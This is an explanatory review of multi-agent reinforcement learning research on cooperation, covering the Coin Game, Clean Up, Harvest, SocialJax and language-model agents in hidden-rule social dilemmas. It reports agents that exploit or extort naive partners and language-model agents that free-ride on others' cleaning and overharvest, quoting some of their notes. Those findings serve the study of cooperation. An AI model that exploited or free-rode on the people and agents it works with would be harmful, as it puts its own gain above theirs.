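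Shapers exploited their partners and earned between 3.95 and 3.99 whether the partner's initial chance of cooperating was about 75%, 50% or 25%. Giving a naive player a summary of the current episode was not enough to make it a shaper. But these results come from one small model that could neither reason in text nor talk to its partner, and negotiation could increase or reduce the exploitation.

The last row shows mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers got it by changing the reward. They raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the highest in the game, so only the partner still had a reason to defect. They also tried giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, which moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

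## What does the Coin Game measure?

The Coin Game is usually the next test for an opponent-shaping method after the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is a small simulated world where cooperating takes several moves, and much of the evidence that such methods work outside payoff-table games comes from it.

### Rules and payoffs

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) introduced the game in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, which first appeared in 2017. Two players, red and blue, move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for moving onto a coin of either colour, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Taking a coin of one's own colour therefore adds 1 to the pair's total, and taking one of the other player's colour subtracts 1.

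Two players that ignore colour score 0 on average. Suppose each collects 20 coins, 10 of each colour. Each gains 20 points and loses 2 for each of the 10 coins of its own colour that the other player collected, so each scores 0. If one player is faster and collects 24 coins while the other collects 16, again with equal numbers of each colour, their total is still 0, but the faster player scores 8 and the slower one −8.

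Lerer and Peysakhovich trained cooperators to maximise both players' total points and defectors to maximise their own. The tournament scores imply that two cooperators earned 68 points each per game and two defectors 2 each. When a defector played a cooperator, the defector earned about 109 and the cooperator about −56. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. By the two-player formula for the self-interest level, agents would have to give away about 35% of their rewards to resolve it, close to the third that the negative payoffs require.

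### Versions of the game

Later researchers changed the board, the coins and the episode length. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-coin version as Khan and colleagues.

| Version | Board | Coins | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5 × 5 | Appear periodically | About 500 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 × 3 | One, alternating in colour | 50 |
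| Khan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | 3 × 3 | One of each colour | 16 |

These differences change what counts as a good score. On a 3 × 3 board whose edges wrap around, a coin that isn't already under a player is on average 1.5 steps away. With one coin that alternates in colour, each cooperator gets a coin about every three steps, which matches the maximum of 1/3 point per step that Zhao and colleagues give. With two coins, neither player has to wait for the other, so perfect cooperators could each earn about twice as much, or roughly 10 points in a 16-step episode.

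Versions of the game also differ in what happens when both players reach a coin together. In the two-coin version, both collect it, so the owner gets 1 and loses 2 while the other player gets 1. Altmann and colleagues instead randomise the order in which agents act. Foerster and colleagues intended both players to collect the coin, but their code always gave it to the red player. Zhao and colleagues, who developed POLA, fixed this and other bugs, which they say make the original results irreproducible. They also shortened the episodes, enlarged the networks and estimated LOLA's gradients differently, so their LOLA scores do not come from a rerun of the 2017 experiment.

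Even the set of available actions may affect scores. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS in two implementations of the game. It scored about 71 points over 240 steps in the original, which has four moves, and averaged about 98 across three runs in the other, which also lets players stay put. The code differed in other ways too, so the extra action may not fully explain the higher score.

### The own-coin rate

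The most common measure of cooperation in this game is the own-coin rate, the share of collected coins that have the collector's own colour. If players collect N coins in total and the rate is p, their joint reward is

N · p − N · (1 − p) = N · (2p − 1).

Players that ignore colour take their own colour 50% of the time, so a rate of 60% shows only a slight preference. Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, and about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its actions. If p is the share of coins that match the colour of the player taking them, the average score per coin is 2p − 1. Agents therefore score about three times as many points per coin at 80% (0.6) as at 60% (0.2).

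The rate doesn't depend on how many coins the players collect. An agent that picks up a single coin of its own colour and no others scores 100%, while an agent that collects nothing has no rate. Pooling both players' coins also hides which player took which coins, as these invented pairs show.

| Pair | A takes (own, B's) | B takes (own, A's) | Own-coin rate | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
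| Both cooperate | 20, 0 | 20, 0 | 100% | 20 and 20 |
| Both barely play | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 100% | 1 and 1 |
| Both defect sometimes | 15, 5 | 15, 5 | 75% | 10 and 10 |
| B exploits A | 10, 0 | 20, 10 | 75% | −10 and 30 |
| Both ignore colour | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 50% | 0 and 0 |

The third and fourth pairs have the same rate, number of coins and joint reward. A report therefore needs to include each player's reward and coin counts by colour. As in the prisoner's dilemma, it also needs to include a test against a defector.

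Zhao and colleagues ran such a test with a scripted player that takes the shortest path to every coin. POLA agents defected against it and scored close to 0, about the best possible score. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) did the same for a shaping method that estimates how an agent's behaviour changes the value of the partner's actions. LOQA agents earned 0.3 per step with one another, slightly less than the 0.35 that pure cooperators earned. Against a player that always defects, they lost only 0.05 per step.

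Lerer and Peysakhovich had already tested their agent, amTFT, with different partners. It adapts tit-for-tat to simulated worlds by estimating how much its partner has gained by defecting, and it defects for a while once that gain is large enough. With a copy of itself, amTFT scored 63 points, compared with 68 for unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, it scored 16 points less than another defector would have, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 less. A partner scored 33 points more by cooperating with amTFT than by defecting, but 41 less by cooperating with an unconditional cooperator than by defecting. A high own-coin rate in self-play would not have shown how each agent fared against a defector or whether its partner benefited from cooperating.

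One version of grim trigger defects forever after the other player makes any move that its own cooperative policy wouldn't have made. When two copies played each other, they earned 2 points each, no better than defectors. A player can often reach a coin by several equally good routes, so a rule that compares moves can count a harmless choice of route as defection.

### How a skilled agent can distort the test

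Khan and colleagues examined the Coin Game while comparing three methods for shaping naive learners. M-FOS uses two networks. Shaper uses one recurrent network, which keeps its memory across episodes while its partner learns and clears it only when it gets a new partner. Good Shepherd, an earlier method, has no memory and acts only on the current board. After training, the researchers froze each agent and paired it with new naive learners.

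The first problem is a mismatch in skill. Late in training, the shaping agent has played many times and its new partner has never played. Khan and colleagues found that the agent could reach every coin first, which left the partner with no reward to learn from. An agent can thus earn a high score by preventing its partner from learning, without steering what it learns. Lerer and Peysakhovich had similarly noticed that a new learner facing a trained defector learned much more slowly because the defector took the coins so quickly.

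Khan and colleagues propose checking that a new agent can learn against a naive learner that has already been trained. The new agent should collect about as many coins as an agent trained against a stationary player. New agents struggled when they saw the board from a fixed viewpoint. After the researchers centred each player's view on itself, new agents learned to collect about as many coins as a trained opponent or either of two scripted greedy players. The researchers also used a frozen, fully trained naive learner as a baseline for the shaping methods, to see how much an agent could earn through experience alone.

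Even with these precautions, Shaper exploited its partners. When it took the first coin of an episode, it chose its own colour only 15% of the time. If the partner had already taken a coin of the partner's own colour, this rose to 25%. After Shaper had defected on a cooperating partner, it went back to its own colour about a quarter of the time, which Khan and colleagues interpret as an occasional reward to keep the partner cooperating.

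The second problem is that the board can reveal what a player did earlier. Suppose both players step onto a red coin together and the new red coin appears under them. The board now shows two players and a red coin on one square. This arrangement means that blue went for red's coin, except at the start of an episode, where it has a probability of 0.12%. Even an agent without memory can therefore respond by taking blue's coins.

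This would explain why Good Shepherd did about as well as Shaper, although it has no memory of past defections. Khan and colleagues conclude that the Coin Game is unsuitable for testing behaviour that extends over time, because simple strategies without memory can shape a partner. The evidence for this explanation of Good Shepherd's result is indirect. A new coin lands under the two players in only about one tie in nine, and Good Shepherd might exploit its partners without retaliating. Retraining Good Shepherd in a game where coins can't appear under players would test the explanation.

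Lerer and Peysakhovich claimed the opposite about their own version. They wrote that agents without memory can't sustain cooperation there because the current state contains no information about the partner's past behaviour. Both claims could be right, since their board is larger and coins appear only periodically, which should leave fewer traces of that behaviour.

### "IPD in the Matrix"

Khan and colleagues also used a more demanding environment, adapted from Melting Pot. In "IPD in the Matrix" (IPD is the iterated prisoner's dilemma), agents move around an 8 × 8 grid and collect two kinds of coin, Cooperate and Defect. Once both have at least one coin, either can fire a beam at the other to start an interaction. The two then receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each agent's probability of cooperating is its share of Cooperate coins, so an agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect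 coins cooperates with a probability of 25%. Both agents freeze for five steps while they see each other's coins, and then the round starts again from new positions.

Each agent sees only part of the grid and can't see what the other has collected until they interact, so memory is more useful. An agent also earns nothing until both have a coin, so preventing its partner from collecting anything is self-defeating.

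However, an agent can still control its partner's options. In the early episodes, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins, and left its partner mostly Cooperate coins. The partner earned some reward from these and learned to collect more of them. By the end, Cooperate coins made up about 40% of the coins Shaper collected and 60% of its partner's, compared with about 10% for naive learners that trained together.

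### Own reward and joint reward

The table gives average rewards per episode from Khan and colleagues' main results, with the sums added. They trained M-FOS with two optimisers, and the table shows the version trained by an evolutionary method, as Shaper and Good Shepherd were.

| Agent | Coin Game: agent | Partner | Sum | IPD in the Matrix: agent | Partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 | 16.16 | 24.35 | 40.51 |
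| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 | 22.44 | 21.49 | 43.93 |
| M-FOS | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 | 15.49 | 23.88 | 39.37 |
| Frozen naive learner | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 6.33 | 6.96 | 13.29 |
| Naive learner, trained alongside partner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 11.12 |

In the Coin Game, Good Shepherd earned the highest reward of the three shaping methods, followed by Shaper and then M-FOS. Ranking them by the sum of both players' rewards reverses the order, although Shaper and Good Shepherd are practically tied. An agent's own reward measures how much it can get out of a naive learner. Good Shepherd's partner got −4.17, much less than the 0.26 it would have got with another naive learner. M-FOS was the only one of the three that left its partner better off than another naive learner would have.

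In "IPD in the Matrix", Shaper leads by both measures. All three methods also left their partners better off than naive learners did, so a method that exploits its partner in the Coin Game won't necessarily harm its partner elsewhere. A good result with naive learners also doesn't guarantee that copies of a method will cooperate with each other. Two Good Shepherd agents both earned 0 when they played each other in "IPD in the Matrix".

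M-FOS's lead in joint reward doesn't mean that it achieved full cooperation. If perfect cooperators can earn about 10 points each in an episode, a sum of 5.40 is roughly a quarter of what was possible. The players could have reached this sum by collecting a few coins, mostly of their own colour, or many coins with frequent defection. For example, six coins with a 95% own-colour rate and 20 coins with a 63.5% rate both give a sum of 5.4 points.

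The ranking by own reward is less certain than it appears in the table. Khan and colleagues describe the ±0.66 on Shaper's score as a standard deviation across 100 seeds, but they also report a median of 3.46, which is 1.17 below the mean. A mean and a median can't differ by more than one standard deviation, so either the label is wrong or the two figures come from different runs. If ±0.66 is a standard error, the gap between Shaper and Good Shepherd could easily be due to chance. Good Shepherd's partner in "IPD in the Matrix" has a mean of 24.35 and a median of 6.84, which looks like a misprint. The main contrast still holds, because M-FOS has the lowest own reward and the highest joint reward of the three by both means and medians.

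However, M-FOS doesn't reliably cooperate. Lee and colleagues trained it with PPO, and in their tournament it earned 0.411 per step against a naive learner, which earned −0.447. Shaper earned the most against the naive learner, 0.534 per step, but their joint reward of −0.220 was the lowest of the four pairs that included a naive learner. The tournament ranked methods by their own reward, so Shaper won even though its joint reward was negative with every partner. More than half of the coins those pairs collected had the wrong colour, and two players that ignored colour would have earned more together.

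### A cheap first test

The best argument for keeping the Coin Game is that it is small. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a LOQA agent in two hours on one graphics processor. Khan and colleagues took about five days on eight graphics processors to train a single shaping method in "IPD in the Matrix". The methods differ, so this doesn't compare the environments alone, but it shows why researchers want to start with one that needs less compute.

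A method's failure in the Coin Game can reveal a limit that the repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't. Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating an agent's policy from experience. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this rule led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while DUOS itself cooperated in 16.4%. In the Coin Game, the rule could only change the size and direction of ordinary policy-gradient steps, and it left them almost unchanged. DUOS therefore learned much like a naive learner, which would not have been clear from its ranking of third out of five.

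Passing is weaker evidence. When Lee and colleagues used the own-coin rate to check their copy of another method, one of two control pairs of naive learners also passed.

Altmann and colleagues used the game to compare incentive schemes, and since 2025 researchers have also used it to study reputation. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) pairs agents at random on a 5 × 5 board with one coin and spreads assessments of their reputations through a social network. Agents can then respond to what a partner did in earlier games, so it matters less whether the board reveals past defection.

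*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a 256-step version from Melting Pot, in which each player's goal is to collect a coin of its own colour before taking one of the other's. A single coin is enough to meet this goal. The paper also defines a hand-written reward that gives a player 1 for a coin of its own colour, subtracts 1 for a coin of the other colour and leaves the partner's reward unchanged. A selfish agent has no reason to take the partner's coins under that reward, so a high own-coin rate would show only that it had learned to tell the colours apart.

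*VS-Bench* (2025) gives the game to vision-language models, which see a picture of a 5 × 5 board and a running count of each type of collection. A model might take the wrong coin because it misread the picture, or take few coins because it navigates badly. Testing it alone on the same board would help show whether its score reflects these errors or how cooperative it is.

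## Why do results differ between Harvest, Clean Up and other simulated worlds?

An agent in Clean Up that never cleans the river may be free-riding on the agents that do, or it may never have learned what cleaning does. Its actions and rewards look the same in both cases. How serious this ambiguity is depends on whether the cooperative behaviour is harder or easier to learn than the selfish one, which varies between worlds.

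### Holding back and doing the work

Poor learning makes agents look more cooperative in Harvest and less cooperative in Clean Up. In Harvest, agents cooperate by limiting how many apples they pick, and an agent too clumsy to find apples also leaves plenty on the trees. This is why Perolat and colleagues' untrained agents did nearly as well for the group as agents at the end of training. In Clean Up, cooperating means doing work that brings no immediate reward, so an agent with no skill looks like a free-rider.

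Clean Up and Harvest also differ in what one agent can achieve alone. In Clean Up, a clean stretch of river helps apples grow even if most of the group is idle, so a hard-working agent can partly make up for the others. One agent's restraint in Harvest can't compensate in this way, because the others can eat whatever it leaves. In an open version of Harvest with seven agents, Guo and colleagues found that a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns. In a version with two rooms, each with one entrance, it took more than one defector to do this, because an agent that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other.

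The worlds also differ in whether agents need to take different roles. In Harvest, all agents face the same temptation and can behave alike. In Clean Up, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out, an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning, so a group needs either permanent cleaners or members who take turns. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) notes that the work and the apples can end up very unevenly divided.

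Even worlds with the same name don't always have the same rules. These are three versions of Clean Up:

| Version | Agents | What cleaning costs | What agents can do to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | Time | Fine the target 50 points, at a cost of 1 |
| Melting Pot | 7 | Time | Remove the target for 50 steps |
| Gallego | 10 | Time and 1 point per shot | Fine the target 50 points and remove it for 25 steps, at a cost of 1 |

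*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) used a version in which the beam only moves its target to a random starting point, and trained agents still fired it 50 to 100 times per episode. Heavy fines lower scores early in training, when agents act more or less at random. Wei and colleagues found that all their methods began with negative returns because untrained agents kept punishing each other by accident, so a low score at that stage is not evidence of meaningful conflict.

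Scarcity also varies between versions of Harvest. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an apple takes 50 steps on average to regrow in an empty spot with two apples nearby, and 200 steps with one nearby. In Guo and colleagues' version, the averages are 200 steps and 1,000 steps, which is a whole episode, so overharvesting is much harder to recover from.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues published an early systematic study of how environment settings affect agents' behavior. Their agents were independent Q-learners with small neural networks. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can use a beam to remove a rival temporarily, which earns no direct reward. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples regrew slowly and removals were long, but rarely when apples were plentiful and removals were short. When apples regrew faster than one agent could collect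 them, agents had no reason to fire and didn't learn to.

In Wolfpack, raising the reward for a joint capture, or widening the area that counts as close to the prey, led to more joint captures. The wolves sometimes cooperated by meeting first and hunting together, and sometimes by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

Leibo and colleagues then kept the worlds fixed and changed the learners.

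| Change to the learner | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more weight to later rewards | More | More |
| Learns from a larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| Has a larger network | More | Less |

The first row goes against what one would expect from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience makes cooperation easier to sustain because retaliation comes later. In Gathering, the benefit of defecting comes later, because an agent spends time aiming and firing before it can collect apples undisturbed. An apple ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 35% at 0.9, so an impatient agent has less reason to attack. Leibo and colleagues offer this explanation for Gathering, but none for Wolfpack.

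They attribute the effect of experience to skill. An agent with more stored experience of its rival gets better at dodging the beam, and this outweighs any improvement in aim. In Wolfpack, more experience helps the wolves learn to hunt together.

Skill also explains why network size has opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack. A larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder, which is aiming in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. The default networks had only two layers of 32 units, so comparing two much larger networks might show little difference. Opposite effects in two worlds are not evidence that more capable agents are generally more or less selfish.

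### Nine worlds and one learning algorithm

Guo and colleagues built SocialJax partly to make such comparisons affordable. It runs on graphics processors and trains agents at least 50 times faster than the public code for Melting Pot. Its nine worlds include the Coin Game, Clean Up, three versions of Harvest and a version of Externality Mushrooms. The Prisoner's Dilemma Arena closely resembles "IPD in the Matrix". The other two work as follows:

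- **Coop Mining:** iron ore pays 1 to an agent that mines it alone. Gold ore pays 8 to each miner, but only if two to four agents strike it within three steps.
- **Gift Refinement:** a token is worth 1 to the agent that consumes it. If an agent gives a token away, the receiver gets three. Agents can pass these on once more, which again triples them.

The researchers used PPO to train agents on their own rewards, on a team reward, and on mixtures that give another agent's reward a fraction of the weight of their own. They also tried social value orientation with a target angle of 90°, which penalises an agent unless the others get all the reward. The table shows average collective returns.

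| World | Own reward | Others count half | Team reward | Angle of 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 162 | 164 | 162 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 283 | 420 | 255 |
| Harvest, one entrance per room | 71 | 311 | 338 | 310 |
| Harvest, two entrances per room | 69 | 292 | 342 | 234 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 | 1,411 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 415 | 398 | 401 |
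| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 | 228 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 | 53 |

In Clean Up, partial sharing and strong altruism both beat a team reward by a wide margin, but in Harvest the team reward beat both, so conclusions about these rewards depend on which world is tested. In the Arena, agents with the 90° target earned less than selfish ones.

The rankings of MAPPO and VDN also vary between worlds. MAPPO, which trains agents with a value estimate based on all agents' observations, did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms. It fell behind PPO with a team reward in Gift Refinement and in the version of Harvest with two entrances per room. VDN, which learns the team's value as the sum of individual agents' values, beat selfish PPO in six worlds, but not in Clean Up.

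The amount of cleaning doesn't explain the gap in Clean Up. Agents cleaned about 110 river tiles with the team reward and 107 with the best mixture, but they earned almost twice as much with the mixture. Agents with the team reward had learned to clean, so the difficulty of assigning credit for a shared reward apparently hurt their performance in some other way, perhaps by affecting when they cleaned or how well they harvested.

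The suite measures cooperation in Harvest by counting the apples left on the map, which can be misleading. In the open version, altruistic agents left 38 apples and agents with the team reward left 24, but the altruistic agents' return was much lower because they avoided apples so that others could have them.

Guo and colleagues attribute the results in Gift Refinement to a strong incentive to free-ride, but the rules suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With each gift, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, so giving is worthwhile for any agent that values another's reward at more than a third of its own. Agents that valued others' rewards at half their own should therefore have made nearly as many gifts as agents with a team reward, but they earned only 299, compared with 505. At least part of this shortfall probably arises because giving is hard to learn when the benefit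 is small and delayed.

The label "individualistic" also needs care. Guo and colleagues use it for agents with a target angle of 0°, which are penalised whenever others earn anything. In Mushrooms, these agents earned 6, compared with 232 for agents that maximised their own reward. The 0° agents have a reason to avoid green mushrooms, which benefit the whole group, while agents that are indifferent to others will eat them.

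### Free-riding, or never having learned to clean

Selfish agents in SocialJax's Clean Up earned nothing. Free-riding could explain this, but there are two other possible explanations. At least three of the seven agents have to clean before apples grow, so an agent that tries cleaning alone gets no reward and may never learn that cleaning makes apples grow. Even agents that had learned this could be stuck, because none of them would gain by being the only cleaner. Willis and colleagues' selfish agents did clean, after training that began with a single agent, which had to clean to get any apples.

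Gallego provides a clearer case of inability. As a baseline for experiments with language models, he trained a Q-learner with hand-made features and a reward shaped to encourage cooperation. It scored 0.77 points per step for the group in Gathering but −0.16 in Clean Up, where a simple script that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans scored 0.10.

Researchers can test whether selfishness explains a failure to cooperate by also training agents with rewards for the group's success. If the agents still fail, their failure with selfish rewards is not good evidence of selfishness. Researchers can also train an agent alone, or place it among scripted cleaners, to see which skills it lacks.

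Schelling diagrams show how much agents earn by free-riding, but they don't explain why results differ between simulated worlds. Hughes and colleagues used agents that could not clean as the free-riders in their diagrams. This is a reasonable way to measure the reward for free-riding, since an agent that can't clean earns the same as one that chooses not to, but it doesn't reveal why an ordinary learner fails to clean. The temptation to free-ride is real: *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same pattern of payoffs among human players, with a defector earning more than a cooperator when the other four cooperated.

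### A gift that nobody sees

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, removes the selfish motive from its task, called Manitokan. Two agents on a small grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each gets another 1 once both doors are open. The first agent to use the key gains nothing by keeping it and has to drop it so the other can open its door. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether anyone left it there. The task is named after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for whoever came next.

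Agents trained with each of nine algorithms, including several designed to work out which agent deserves credit for a shared reward, opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Agents trained with MAPPO and two other methods did learn to open their own doors, so they could use the key. But they learned to drop it only rarely, apparently because an agent that drops the key too early loses its own reward.

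Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Telling them their own previous action helped, but only with a plain policy-gradient method. That information lets an agent connect the shared reward to having dropped the key earlier. MAPPO and two other specialised algorithms still failed with the same information, and Malenfant and Richards can't fully explain why.

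The successful agents still varied a lot from run to run. The researchers made learning more reliable by adding a term to the update, which they derived from how the shared reward depends on the agents' policies. Two versions of LOLA reached a similar typical success rate but were less stable. To use the new term, an agent must know which part of its reward is individual and which is shared.

Scoring agents in the Manitokan task by how often they pass on the key would class them as selfish, even though they have nothing to gain by keeping it. Clean Up has a similar problem, because the apples appear at a distance from the river and an agent eating them may not see who did the cleaning. The Manitokan task is deliberately extreme, with a tiny field of view and no communication, so the failure rates themselves wouldn't carry over to richer worlds.

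### Programs that language models write

In Gallego's experiments, a language model wrote the agents' program, which avoids the learning problem. The program could read the full state of the world and call ready-made functions for finding paths. In Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6's first programs earned the group an average of −1.01 points per step. After three rounds of revision, the average rose to 1.14 or 1.37, depending on the feedback. The better programs for Clean Up adjusted the number of cleaners to the level of pollution, and those for Gathering divided the map into territories.

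The comparison with the Q-learner therefore doesn't measure how cooperative the two agents are, because a program with a map and a pathfinder doesn't have to learn by trial and error that the river matters.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) added a second layer, in which a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions given to the policy-writing model. The agent tested the results and kept the changes that raised a chosen score, which was the group's efficiency in some runs and the return of the worst-off agent in others. Clean Up had ten agents and Gathering had four. The table gives averages over two runs.

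| World and goal | Model writing the policy | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, efficiency | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Clean Up, worst-off agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Clean Up, efficiency | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Clean Up, worst-off agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gathering, efficiency | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.49 | 0.98 | 582 |
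| Gathering, efficiency | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.52 | 0.96 | 576 |

In Clean Up, the most efficient programs made some agents clean permanently, and those agents lost a point for each cleaning shot. The coding agent added a fairness mechanism, usually a rota, in all four runs that aimed to help the worst-off agent and in none of the four that aimed for efficiency. Sharing the work reduced the group's total by almost nothing with Gemini, but by about a sixth with Claude Sonnet, which had more trouble implementing the rota. Gathering needed no such mechanism, because all its agents face the same situation and an efficient division of the map is already close to fair.

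Too much cleaning can lower the group's reward. In one run of a rival method that improved only the prompt, every agent cleaned and none ate, and the group lost 2.87 points per step despite a perfect equality score of 1.00.

One program controls all the agents, and the search scores it by the result for all of them, so the dilemma becomes a scheduling problem. Gallego calls the resulting cooperation "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". Suppose ten agents follow a rota and share the apples evenly. If the owner of one agent swapped in a program that skips its cleaning turns, that agent would save a point for every cleaning shot it doesn't fire and have more time to eat, while bearing only about a tenth of the loss from a dirtier river. The search doesn't check whether such a change would benefit that agent. One could test this by fixing nine copies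 of the program and optimising the tenth for its own return. Gallego leaves agents with different programs to future work.

Gallego's set-up removes the dilemma because one designer optimises all the agents' behaviour together, not because the agents share code. Guo and colleagues also used a single network for all agents in their main experiments, but with individual rewards, each agent's experience still pushed the network towards that agent's own gain. Separate networks gave nearly the same learning curves.

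### Language models that have to discover the rules

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put language models into the worlds as separate players, told each one that only its own score counts, and hid some of the rules. In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades, and an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order before its beam has any effect. This world has about 58 million possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness affect how many points it gives and how fast it regrows, and the agents have to find out how.

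Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules, and carry notes from one trial to the next. This helps to tell whether an agent that doesn't clean is unable or unwilling, because one that cleaned well in the second trial and stops by the fifth has shown that it knows how.

The researchers tested eight models, each in teams of five copies and under three sets of rules. They measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with

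effective number of cleaners = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. If all five do equal amounts, the result is 5. If one does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. For seven of the eight models, this number fell from trial to trial.

A falling number could mean free-riding or a sensible division of labour, so Guo and colleagues also looked at each team's total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning about as much as before, and their returns held up or rose, which fits specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less and earned less, although they had already learned the tools. Some of these agents recorded the decision in their notes: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored low early on because it had not yet learned how to clean, taking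 324 steps on average to clear its first piece of waste in the first trial. It cleaned more later as it learned.

In OpenHarvest, no team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. The prompt includes the rule that a patch eaten bare never recovers, so ignorance of regrowth can't explain these failures. Knowledge of the hidden payoffs doesn't explain the differences between models either.

| Model | Payoffs known | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Average return |
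|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |

Dividing the return by the points per apple gives about 16 apples per agent for Claude and 14 for each of the other two. Claude's lead over GPT-6-Sol therefore comes roughly equally from eating more apples and from eating apples worth more points. Getting more points per apple depends on what other agents do as well as on skill, since waiting for an apple to ripen helps only if nobody else takes it first.

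The researchers also put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. Claude's return fell far below what it earned among copies of itself, but the team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped limiting its harvest and earned about as much as the rest. It wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The orchard died as quickly as it did with the less restrained models.

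Schelling diagrams for the two worlds help explain the contrast. The researchers made them by instructing copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group or only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than a defector did when nobody cooperated, because somebody has to clean before anyone can eat. In OpenHarvest, an agent earned more by defecting, however many others cooperated. A single Claude agent could make the sacrifice of keeping the river clean, but it could not stop four others from eating the last apples. OpenHarvest does have a beam that sends its target away for 12 steps, but Claude wrote in another note that hitting the worst offender once or twice had made no difference.

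## Does cooperation survive a rerun or a change of partner?

Claude limited its harvest in OpenHarvest when all five agents were copies of Claude, but stopped limiting it when four of the five were other models. A researcher who tested only copies would have reported that Claude shows restraint. Much of the evidence for learned cooperation comes from self-play, in which an agent is tested with copies of itself or the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it is tested with agents trained separately or by other methods. Even when the partners stay the same, another team that repeats the training can get a different result.

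### Why copies are easy partners

Copies of a player share its conventions, including arbitrary ones, so a high self-play score can hide a failure to cooperate with other partners. For example, a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could defect in the first round, cooperate in the second, and from then on cooperate only with partners that opened the same way. At the standard payoffs, two copies of this player earn 298 points each over 100 rounds, compared with 300 each for two tit-for-tat players. With a tit-for-tat partner, the same player earns 107. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the defection, so its opening doesn't match, and both players defect from the fourth round on.

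Two copies of a policy also have the same expected return in a symmetric game, so neither can exploit the other on average. Self-play therefore doesn't show whether an agent would exploit a weaker partner, or whether a stronger partner could exploit it. For example, M-FOS cooperates with a copy of itself but extorts naive learners, and an unconditional cooperator does as well in self-play as tit-for-tat.

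An easier cross-play test pairs agents from separate runs of the same method. Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents passed this test in the prisoner's dilemma but lost about half their payoff in Bach or Stravinsky. A harder test pairs agents with partners trained by another method or designed to free-ride or retaliate.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, the suite that includes Clean Up and Commons Harvest, makes the harder test its main measurement. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, compare the task to building self-driving cars without knowing whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The test works as follows:

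1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in one of the worlds. They may use any method and train for as long as they like.
2. The evaluators fill some of the places in that world with focal agents and the rest with a background population that the focal agents have never met.
3. All the agents play without any further training. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

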